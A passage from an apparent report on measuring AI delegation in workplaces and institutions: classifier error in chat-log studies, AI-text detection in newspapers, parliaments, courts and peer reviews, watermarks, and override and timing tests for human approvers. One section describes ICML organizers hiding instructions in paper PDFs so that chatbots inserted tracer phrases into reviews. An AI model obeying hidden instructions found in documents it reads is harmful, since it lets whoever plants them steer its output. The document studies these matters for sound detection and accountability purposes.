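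OpenAI and Microsoft have mostly published figures on how much people use their tools. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of people other than software developers who use its agent Codex through an organization's account grew 189-fold from August 2025, though growth that fast usually starts from a very small number. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes leading firms as moving "from assistance to delegation", meaning that they give whole tasks to agents. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* draws on trillions of anonymized signals from its office software and a survey of 20,000 workers. Such signals can measure precisely how much people use a product without showing who made the decisions.

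### Whose use is missing

The pilot with outside researchers covered only individual accounts. It left out Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, which organizations buy, and all API traffic. The data would not include a personnel department that discusses candidates with Claude on a company account, or a résumé-screening program that sends Claude every application. The pilot therefore misses many of the workplace decisions that people hand to Claude, probably including the most automated ones. Its percentages could be too high or too low for the workplace, because individual accounts mix work with homework, hobbies and private troubles.

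A single provider's logs also cover only part of each person's chatbot use. Suppose everyone in an office uses two chatbots, and each provider's logs show that 30% of the staff have let its chatbot settle a decision. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if the two groups are the same people, to 60%, if they don't overlap. Each provider would report 30% either way, so counts of people tend to be too low. The share of conversations in which a chatbot settles a decision will be too low if people take their decisions to a competitor's product, and too high if they prefer this one for decisions.

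Employers' logs miss whatever staff do on personal accounts. In the German survey described earlier, about two-thirds of the employees who used AI had found their main tool themselves. Unlogged use is also likely to include more of what people want to hide. If a firm announces that it will read its chatbot logs, recorded delegation may fall within a week because managers have switched to using AI on their phones.

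### When a classifier has to give an answer

A model required to judge every conversation will do so even when there is nothing to judge. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a researcher who asks about each user's attitude to running. If a user only wants book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they prefer sitting down. Similarly, if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something, however small. It can then make the problem sound worse when it describes clusters of conversations, because its instructions encourage it to name harmful behavior clearly. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Counts of bad behavior based on such questions will therefore be too high.

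The usual remedy is to offer "not applicable" as an answer. Shao and colleagues did so, but the option doesn't always work. When rating the stakes, Claude labeled 34% of conversations as having no actionable task, but when rating who controlled the task, it seems to have answered "not applicable" for only 2%. It apparently rated who was in control in tens of thousands of conversations that it had also labeled as having no actionable task. If it labeled all of those conversations human-led, excluding them would lower the human-led share from 72% to under 60%.

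Researchers can measure these errors only by comparing the classifier's answers with human ones. For each question, Shao and colleagues labeled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The classifier agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until it agreed every time. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they measured it on the same conversations they had used to revise the wording. Even ten correct answers on ten new conversations would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 26%. WildChat users also have more casual and creative conversations than Claude users, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude data.

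Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would also pass if fewer than 5% of the conversations were severe.

### Correcting for classifier error

If a researcher knows how often a classifier is wrong, she can correct its results. Let q be the share of conversations it flags, s its detection rate (the share of true cases it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of non-cases it flags). With a true prevalence of π,

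q = sπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of conversations as containing a delegated decision. It detects 80% of the conversations that contain one and wrongly flags 3% of those that don't. The true prevalence is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. In 100,000 conversations, about 2,600 would contain a delegated decision, and the classifier would flag 2,080 of them. It would also flag about 2,920 of the other 97,400, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

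The table gives the true prevalence for other error rates when the classifier flags 5%.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 3% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 4% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For behavior this uncommon, the false-positive rate affects the estimate much more than the detection rate does, because non-cases are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Raising the false-positive rate from 3% to 4% halves the estimate, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% barely changes it.

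A bigger log doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. With 250,000 conversations, the sampling error on a flagged share of 5% is less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if the researcher estimated the false-positive rate by reading 1,000 conversations without a delegated decision, her figure of 3% has a margin of about one percentage point either way. The true prevalence could then be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.9%, even if she knew the detection rate exactly. Reading another few thousand conversations would narrow that range more than having Claude classify another million.

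Very rare behavior is even harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues found a severe rate of 0.076%. If the whole procedure wrongly flagged just 4 in every 10,000 ordinary conversations as severe, more than half of the severe cases it found would be false flags. Showing that the error rate is lower than that would require checking about 7,500 ordinary conversations and finding no false flags. The procedure also misses some true cases, because the first, small model sends the larger model only about 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale.

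Changes over time are easier to measure, as long as the error rates stay the same. In the example, a two-point rise in true prevalence would raise the flagged share by 0.77 × 2, or about 1.5 points, whatever the starting level. But switching to a newer model as the classifier changes both error rates, and a change in who the users are can change them too. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether behavior had changed or whether different people had begun leaving ratings.

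### Where the chat data and the surveys disagree

Logs and surveys give different pictures of what people use AI for. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American workers in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. They then compared the results with chat data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Across 332 kinds of task, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

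Much of the disagreement comes from how classifiers sort the chats. The task list, from the US occupational database O*NET, often combines an activity with its purpose, but a chat usually shows only the activity. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a clause is drafting a legal document, but her chat looks like editing. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of chats are classified as editing written materials, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The ten largest tasks account for 46% to 61% of the chats in each company's data, compared with 22% of AI use in the survey.

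This matters for decisions because a conversation's purpose is almost all that identifies it as part of one. In the survey, the task with the largest share of AI use was directing an organization's operations, at 4.1%. Its share of the chat data was 0.0% for OpenAI and Microsoft and 0.2% for Anthropic. Managers surely use these chatbots, so the classifiers must have labeled their conversations as writing, research or data analysis. A researcher who searched the logs by task for management decisions would find almost none.

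The survey is imperfect too, since it relies on self-reports, covers only ten tasks per worker and uses O*NET's odd assignment of editing to occupations. Some of the mismatch disappears when Bick and colleagues merge the 332 tasks into nine broad groups. The OpenAI and Anthropic data then have a correlation of 0.94 with each other, but neither correlates above 0.6 with the survey. Both companies' data exclude employer accounts, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

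Bick and colleagues point out another problem with counting chats. The number of chats about a task depends on how often people do it, how often they use AI for it, and how many chats they need each time. Suppose two managers each use a chatbot for ten decisions. One asks a single question per decision and follows the answer. The other starts ten chats per decision, questions the reasoning and then decides for herself. The second manager produces 91% of the chats (100 of 110), although half of the decisions were delegated, all by the first manager. Counting chats will therefore tend to understate delegation, especially in data such as OpenAI's, where each message counts as a chat.

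A researcher could avoid several of these problems by asking users about their own logged conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) does part of this by linking a survey of Claude users to their usage data through Anthropic's privacy tool. People who used Claude in the most automated way were also those who expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year. Researchers could use the same method to ask people whether they followed Claude's advice and who else knew, though people might be less candid with the company that holds their conversations.

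### What happened after the chat

A chat log doesn't show whether a manager hired the finalist the chatbot recommended, so a researcher has to choose what to count as delegation. Counting every request for a decision makes the estimate too high, because it includes people who ignored the answer. Counting only users who later say they followed the answer makes it far too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report what they did.

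Sharma and colleagues tried the stricter approach. Signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, such as the regretted messages mentioned earlier, appeared in 0.018% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.016% to 0.021%. The interval is narrow only because the sample is large. Sharma and colleagues consider the figure a likely lower bound, since people may regret something without telling Claude, or never realize they had anything to regret.

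Some requests would not look like delegation. A manager who asks only for a summary of each candidate, then hires the one with the warmer summary, may have let the chatbot decide without asking it to choose. These transcripts also wouldn't show whether she told the personnel director how she chose, so a log alone can't separate open delegation from undisclosed delegation.

### Why the logs can't name organizations

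The public would often like to know about particular institutions, such as whether a certain bank lets Claude decide loan applications. Anthropic's rules for releasing data are designed to prevent anyone from finding this out. Under these rules, linking an identifiable organization to a non-public activity counts as a harm, even if no individual is exposed. The minimum cluster size also removes any behavior that too few accounts share. If one ministry delegated decisions in an unusual way, the results would not show it.

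These limits are likely to become stricter. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users in the pilot data. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare behavior. Each study also draws a new random sample, so researchers can't follow the same people to see whether they delegate more over time.

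Weaker privacy protection would also make measurement harder, because a manager might stop typing such questions if she thought her employer could recognize her in published data. For now, an auditor who wants to know how much one organization delegates has to ask it for its own logs. She would then depend on what the organization had kept and chose to share, much as the Dutch auditors depended on the lists government bodies gave them.

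## Finding traces of AI in documents and records

Chatbots choose words in slightly different proportions than people do, so researchers can estimate how much of an institution's published writing comes from AI without questioning its staff or seeing its logs. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, point out that this works even for bodies exempt from disclosure, such as the US Department of Defense. But these estimates don't show whether AI made the decisions, because a manager who lets a chatbot choose between two job finalists may well write the offer letter herself.

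### Estimating a share for the whole collection

A researcher can estimate how much of a collection AI wrote without deciding which documents it wrote. The mixture method treats the collection as a blend, with a share α written by AI and 1 − α by people. Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of the sentences people write and 5% of those a chatbot writes. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in the collection, then

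α = (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 10%

This accuses nobody, because almost two-thirds of the sentences containing "pivotal" still came from people.

Real analyses use many words at once. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) applied the method to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge each other's papers. The researchers took reviews known to be human and gave a chatbot the same reviewing instructions to produce an AI set. From the two sets they learned how often each word occurs in human and AI reviews. They checked the procedure on blends whose AI share they knew, then applied it to new reviews. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) gives the formula for a single sentence:

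L(α) = (1 − α)H + αA

H is the probability of the sentence's words if a person wrote it, and A is the probability if AI wrote it. The estimate is the value of α that maximizes the average of log L over all sentences.

The estimate depends on an accurate human baseline. If writers in some field used "pivotal" in 1.4% of their sentences long before chatbots existed, comparing them with the average writer gives an estimated AI share (α) of 10% when the true share is zero. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* therefore compares a pooled baseline with separate ones for each country and field, and tests both on publications from 2021 as a placebo.

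A similar error arises when people pick up phrases from the AI text they read. If human use of "pivotal" rises from 1% to 1.2%, the estimated α is 5% even if nobody uses AI. A baseline of recent human writing would correct this, but researchers can no longer be sure that people wrote the recent text they collect.

The unit also needs care. An α of 10% could mean that AI wrote one document in ten, or a tenth of every document.

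### Judging documents one at a time

The alternative is to run a detector on each document and count the flags. A detector might catch 90% of AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 2% of 1,000 documents, the detector would flag 18 of the 20 AI documents and about 10 of the 980 human ones. The estimate would be 2.8%, and more than a third of the flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 30%, the detector would flag 270 of the 300 AI documents and 7 of the 700 human ones. The estimate would be 27.7%, and only one flag in 40 would be wrong. Such a detector is therefore poor at dating the start of AI use but quite good at measuring it once it is common.

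A researcher can correct for these errors as with chat logs, and this is easier with documents because anything published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was almost certainly written by a human. The share of these older documents that a detector flags gives its false-positive rate directly.

Detectors have also improved a lot. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* used the mixture method because detectors were unstable in 2024. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer detectors on about 36,000 documents. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, and Pangram flagged none.

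Most disagreements now concern human text edited by AI. One of the benchmarks includes human texts in which AI changed a median of 2% of the words, and Desai and colleagues count these as AI prose. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Two accurate detectors could therefore report very different shares of AI text for an office whose staff have AI polish everything they write.

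Much of the evidence below comes from Pangram. Its employees helped write some of the studies, and the company gave a grant or free access for others. Outside tests have found its detector accurate, but any blind spot it has will recur across the studies that use it, so results from other methods are especially useful.

### Newspapers, ministries and parliaments

The best comparison of detected and disclosed AI text comes from newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-written. False positives can explain little of this, because Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022.

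The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. If that rate held for all flagged articles, about 8.8% of all articles would contain undisclosed AI text. The figure is rough because sampling one article per newspaper overweights papers that publish fewer articles. It is also unclear what readers were entitled to expect, since 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI.

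In three national newspapers, Russell and colleagues found AI text in 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by guests such as politicians and chief executives. These figures are from 2025, and the rates have probably risen since. Desai and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 1,000 newer articles, and it labeled 812 human. They chose the articles to test detectors, so the remaining 188 do not give a new rate for the press.

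In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise, from a lower base, in two parliaments. Instead of using Pangram, they trained a simple word-based classifier on texts from before modern chatbots and on AI versions of those texts. They applied it to written statements in the UK Parliament and to motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They left out speeches because transcribed spoken language would have complicated the comparison.

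| | First period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text flagged | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (2026) |
| UK, at least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (2026) |
| Sweden, whole text flagged | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph flagged | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The share flagged in the first period serves as the false-positive rate, so about 13 of the 15.5 points in the UK paragraph figure reflect a real change in the texts. Some of that change could come from the detector, because Suvanto and colleagues trained it on output from two recent models and it may have missed more of what older models wrote in 2023. They also searched the texts for the names of popular chatbots and related terms, and found no disclosure of AI use.

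Atkinson and O'Bryan compared the US and Chinese governments using 3,068 documents from ten public sources. In 2021, the AI share of the text was close to zero in every source. By early 2026, it averaged 5% in the US sources and 7% in the Chinese ones, though only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The highest Chinese figure, 13%, was for the regulator that writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. The highest US figure, 10%, was for *Military Review*, an Army journal of essays.

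They found no AI text in releases from the White House science office, but they had only five from 2026. A sample that small could plausibly contain no AI text even if as many as 45% of such releases did. They had 86 AI-related entries from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, so the absence of a signal there is stronger evidence.

Evidence on companies is thinner. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite work at the research group Epoch AI on executives' prepared remarks for earnings calls. Communications staff often write such remarks, so AI text in them would be weak evidence of who set the company's strategy.

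### Drafting and deciding

The main objection to using text as evidence of delegated decisions is that people can have AI write a document without letting it make the decision. When a chatbot replaces the aide who drafts a minister's statements, the same people may still make the policy. Text can also fail to reveal decisions that were delegated, because a manager who lets a chatbot choose a candidate but writes the letter herself leaves no trace of AI in it.

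The objection came up publicly in August 2026, when Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI," and the *Journal*'s opinion editor defended the piece as his genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) uses the case to introduce a detector for the source of a text's ideas instead of its wording.

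IdeaLens reads an outline that lists a document's points in order. The researchers trained it on outlines of a million web documents that Pangram had labeled human or AI, paraphrasing each outline to remove the original wording. They then had AI write documents from increasingly detailed plans. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents written from only a topic, but 7% of those written from a full outline of a human text. Pangram still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines.

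In the reverse case, which is closer to hidden delegation, seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the scientists' stories and Pangram flagged 8%. With 50 stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Short stories are also very different from personnel files, and Rajendhran and colleagues warn against treating a flag as proof about any one text.

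The ideas in a document are more closely tied to the decision than its wording is, but AI can supply the ideas even when a person made the decision. For example, an official who has already decided to refuse a permit can ask a chatbot for reasons to put in the letter. Text is most informative when the document has to contain both a verdict and the reasons for it, and when one person is responsible for both. Peer reviews fit this description well, unlike news articles and press releases. Court rulings and written assessments of an employee or a benefits claim also fit it well, although clerks and assistants often draft them.

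### AI-written reviews at ICLR

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analyzed the published reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. The detector made by Pangram, where Emi works, classed 15,899 of the reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. It classed none of the human-written reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

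ICLR's rules required reviewers to disclose any use of AI. Emi did not count how many did, so the 21% includes an unknown number who disclosed their use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) extracted the disclosure statements from 19,525 papers submitted to the same conference. Researchers could match these statements with a detector's flags, paper by paper, to show how much AI writing in the papers was not disclosed.

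Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that human reviews gave an average score of about 4.1 and fully AI-generated reviews gave 4.4. Emi argues that reviewers must have handed over the judgment as well as the wording, because the averages would have been the same if they had only used AI to word their own opinions.

That is possible, but lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and they would have given higher scores without it. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same paper would at least rule out differences between papers. Equal averages would not have shown that reviewers chose their own scores either, because if a chatbot were as strict as people are, reviewers could copy all its scores without changing the average.

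### Reviewers who had promised not to use AI

A few months later another AI conference, ICML, measured breaches of an explicit promise not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the conference's organizers, describes two sets of rules. Policy A banned any use of AI in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organizers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either, so everyone under Policy A had agreed to the ban.

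The organizers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper that a chatbot given the file would see but a person reading it would not. The instruction told the chatbot to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew the phrases for each paper at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. When both phrases turned up in a review, a person checked that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction.

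ICML's organizers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. Each paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", and a reviewer who fails in the job can have their own papers rejected. The organizers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonging to 398 of the 506 reviewers. An earlier version of their announcement linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and they corrected it a week later.

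The strength of this design is that it leads to very few false accusations. An ordinary detector that wrongly flags one text in 10,000 would still lead to about four false accusations in 40,000 reviews. The ICML organizers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the Policy A reviews. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which describes the approach they used, obtains this kind of guarantee partly by discarding some reviews and some marks. Its method produced no false flags in tests on older ICLR reviews with 100 marked AI reviews mixed in.

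The design misses a great deal, though, because it catches only reviewers who gave the chatbot the file and pasted the answer with the phrases intact. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the review or removing the instruction, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Some chatbots ignored the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests beforehand.

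Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, which implies a total of roughly 80,000. But only reviews under Policy A could break the promise, and the paper does not give that number. If half of all reviews were under Policy A, the rate of detected violations was 2%. Allowing for chatbots that ignored the instruction one time in five raises the count from 795 to about 990. If also only one in five violators left the phrases in, the true count was about 5,000, or 12% of Policy A reviews. The share of violators who left the phrases in is a guess, and it affects the estimate more than all the measured quantities, so the ICML figure is a firm minimum but barely limits how high the true count could be.

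The gap between this 1% or 2% and the 21% at ICLR doesn't show that promises work. The two conferences used different methods, and a detector catches many reviews that the hidden phrases would miss. People who accept a ban on AI are also likely to be less keen on using it.

Only 51 of the 506 reviewers were caught using AI in more than half of their reviews. The rest may have used it only when they were short of time, or used it for all their reviews and edited most of the output.

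A flagged review is better evidence of delegation than AI-written prose alone, because a chatbot could read the hidden instruction only if the reviewer gave it the paper. A reviewer who wrote her own review and pasted only that text into a chatbot for polishing would have broken Policy A without being caught. A flag does not prove that a chatbot chose the score, and the organizers make no claim about intentions.

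An employer could mark job applications in the same way, but this would not detect the manager with two finalists, because the phrases would appear in the chatbot's recommendation, which she never showed to anyone. The method works only when a decision comes with written reasons, and it is likely to work best before people hear about it.

### Court filings, rulings and invented citations

Most research on AI text in courts covers filings rather than judges' decisions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses a random sample of 1,600 complaints that opened US federal civil cases between 2019 and 2026. The share flagged by Pangram, an AI-text detector, rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT's release. If the sample is spread evenly over the years, the 18% figure has a margin of error of about five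 percentage points.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) reached a similar figure without Pangram by applying three measures of writing style to complaints filed by people without lawyers. The estimate was 13.9% of complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, excluding those on standard court forms and subtracting the share flagged before the release. Courts dismissed 61% of the flagged complaints and 54% of the others. These plaintiffs were handling their own cases, so the figures show how quickly AI drafting spread but are not evidence about officials' decisions.

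Evidence of AI use in rulings comes mostly from self-reports. Northwestern's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the federal judges who answered a survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work. But only 1.8% said they used AI to draft documents such as orders and opinions, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026).

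Judges may be honestly mistaken about whether AI was used in their own rulings. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew opinions that cited nonexistent material. An intern had used AI for one and a law clerk for the other, and the judges had not noticed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). In interim guidance, the courts' administrative office now warns against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI and suggests that judges consider disclosing its use, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The office declined to release the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

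An invented citation is unusually strong evidence because it shows that AI probably produced the passage and that nobody who signed the document looked up the source. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified more than 1,700 cases involving AI fabrications by July 2026, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). That month a federal judge in Michigan accused the US government of probably citing an AI fabrication.

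The count is a poor guide to how many people use AI, because it includes only those who missed an invented citation and were then found out. If AI invents a citation in 10% of the filings it helps with, lawyers miss 10% of those, and someone notices half of what remains, then one AI-assisted filing in 200 is exposed. At these made-up rates, 1,700 cases would represent 340,000 filings. If new models invent citations half as often, AI use could double without changing the count. The count can also rise without any increase in AI use if opposing lawyers start checking citations.

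### Officials' chatbot records

Public-records laws can let outsiders see the questions an official asked an AI, which published documents lack. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the UK's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

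Those questions show that he sought advice, but not what he did with it. For a permit or a grant, a requester could ask for both the conversation and the decision file to see whether the official followed the chatbot's advice.

However, one minister's conversations can't show how common such use is, and journalists naturally pick prominent people. A better study would request records from the same week for a random sample of officials and report how many requests were refused or found nothing. This would still probably miss deleted conversations and, like employers' logs, anything on personal accounts.

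### Editing, and a watermark for groups

Workers in the interviews described earlier took pride in editing the signs of AI out of their text. Software that does this automatically has become less effective. Rajendhran and colleagues found that such tools and similar attacks lowered Pangram's detection rate by about five percentage points on average. Rewriting by hand still works very well, as Pangram's 8% detection rate on the human-written stories shows. Detectors will therefore underestimate AI use where people have the most reason to hide it.

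AI companies could make their text easier to recognize with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice. But paraphrasing with a second AI model removes most of an ordinary watermark, and users resent being tracked. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) proposes a watermark that reveals how much AI text a group produces but very little about any single text. The idea comes from randomized response, the survey method that uses a spinner.

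A secret key sorts every possible answer from the chatbot into "green" or "red". Suppose half are green. The chatbot drafts an answer and sends it if it is green. If it is red, the chatbot sends it with a probability of 37% and otherwise starts again. About 73% of the answers it sends will then be green, compared with 50% of texts by people, who know nothing of the key. If g is the green share in a collection, the share written by the chatbot is

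α = (g − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50)

If 54.6% of the texts in a collection are green, the estimated share written by AI (α) is 20%. Each green text in that collection has only a 27% chance of being AI-written, so it would be unfair to accuse its author of using AI.

Like the spinner, this method makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 documents, the margin of error in this example is about ±9.5 percentage points. In the researchers' test with 100 essays and a weaker privacy setting, the typical error was about 11 points. That is precise enough to tell whether a ministry uses AI for a tenth or half of its assessments, but not to track its use from year to year.

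Han and Hashimoto hope people will stop disguising their text once the text can no longer expose them. An AI company would have to adopt the watermark, then either share the key or do the counting itself. Text from any other company's chatbot would count as human-written.

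## Testing whether the human approver still decides

In many workplaces, software makes a recommendation, a person approves it, and everyone involved knows that this is how the process works. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* cites a 2026 survey of software teams in which human approval was the most common control on AI agents, covering 73% of them. Such figures don't show whether the approvals change any decisions. The personnel director who signs software-ranked shortlists counts as a control even if she would have signed any list.

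### Why agreement proves little

Suppose an AI and a loan officer separately judge the same loan applications. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match, so the AI and the officer agree in 82% of cases, even though the officer never saw the AI's recommendation.

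Splitting the records by the AI's recommendation doesn't show whether the AI influenced the officer. If half of the applicants deserve a loan, the officer approves 82% of those the AI would accept and 18% of those it would refuse. This 64-point gap exists only because both read the same files.

To measure influence, a researcher has to switch the recommendation and leave everything else alone. This is the quantity I from the hiring example, applied to an approver:

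I = P(officer approves loan | AI recommends approval) − P(officer approves loan | AI recommends refusal)

For the independent officer, I is 0. The formula counts loan approvals rather than approvals of the AI's recommendations, because a rubber-stamping officer approves 100% of recommendations both before and after the switch, so counting those would show no change. If officers never do the opposite of what the AI advises just because the AI advised it, I is also the share of decisions that the recommendation determines.

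Researchers can't show an officer the same file twice with opposite advice, because she would remember the first time. They therefore look for indirect signs of influence or compare groups of similar files.

### Override rates

The easiest sign to measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the approver rejects or changes. To calculate it, an organization needs only a log of what the software recommended and what the person decided.

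The independent loan officer, whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would override 18% of its recommendations. If a real officer overrides 3%, she may be judging one file in six herself and accepting the AI's recommendation on the rest. But her mistakes may overlap with the AI's, because both find the same applications hard. If they were wrong about exactly the same files, her decisions would always match the AI's, even if she never saw its recommendations. A 3% override rate could therefore occur with heavy delegation or with none.

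The override rate also depends on what the software asks people to approve. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes "tune them out" when a task brings dozens of requests, and it introduced a mode in which users approve the whole plan at the start. A company that switched to this mode could report a much higher override rate even if no one had become more careful.

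Overrides are more informative when somebody knows the right answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game and decided 1,440 times whether to adopt an AI's suggestion. They missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and wrongly relied on misleading ones at a rate of 1.5%, which suggests they were judging the suggestions for themselves. But quiz experts know many of the answers and find out within moments if they were wrong, while a loan officer may wait years to learn that a loan was bad.

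An organization can get a better measure than the raw override rate by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random sample of files. Suppose officers who can't see the recommendation disagree with the AI in 18% of files, and officers who can see it override it in 3%. Seeing the recommendation would then remove five-sixths of the disagreement. This design accounts for mistakes that officers and the AI share, because they affect both groups alike, and no applicant receives a deliberately altered recommendation. Its weakness is that officers may read a file more carefully without a recommendation, or they may rush and disagree with the AI more often by mistake.

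### Seconds per decision

If an approver spends less time on a file than anyone would need to read it, she can't have formed her own view. A researcher can work out the minimum reading time from the file's length, then count the approvals made in less time. At 250 words a minute, for example, a 1,000-word file takes four minutes.

The best-known case predates today's chatbots. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software called PXDX compared each test or procedure with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took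 10 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether the patient receives care. It declined to give the reporters further details. In May, after Congress had taken an interest, ProPublica quoted a spokesperson who welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators and correct "mischaracterizations".

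Decision counts can show how little time an approver had for each case. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Even working eight hours a day on nothing else, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds on average for each claim. An outsider can make this calculation, without timing anyone, for any organization that discloses how many decisions it makes and how many people approve them.

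Averages can hide a few careful reviews, though. If doctors spent five minutes on one claim in 500 and 0.6 seconds on each of the others, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. An experienced approver may also need only moments for a simple case. Long times are even weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while its reader is at lunch, and staff who know their employer is timing them can easily leave files open on purpose. Decision times are therefore most useful for showing that independent review was impossible.

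### Cases on either side of a cutoff

Software often turns a score into a recommendation at a fixed cutoff, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Suppose a court's software scores defendants from 1 to 100 for the risk that they will miss their trial, and recommends detention for scores of 60 or above. Defendants who score 59 and 60 are nearly identical, but judges see opposite recommendations for them. If judges release 80% of those who score 59 and 55% of those who score 60, the recommendation decided the outcome for about 25% of these defendants. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The same comparison works for caseworkers whose software recommends investigating a family above a certain score.

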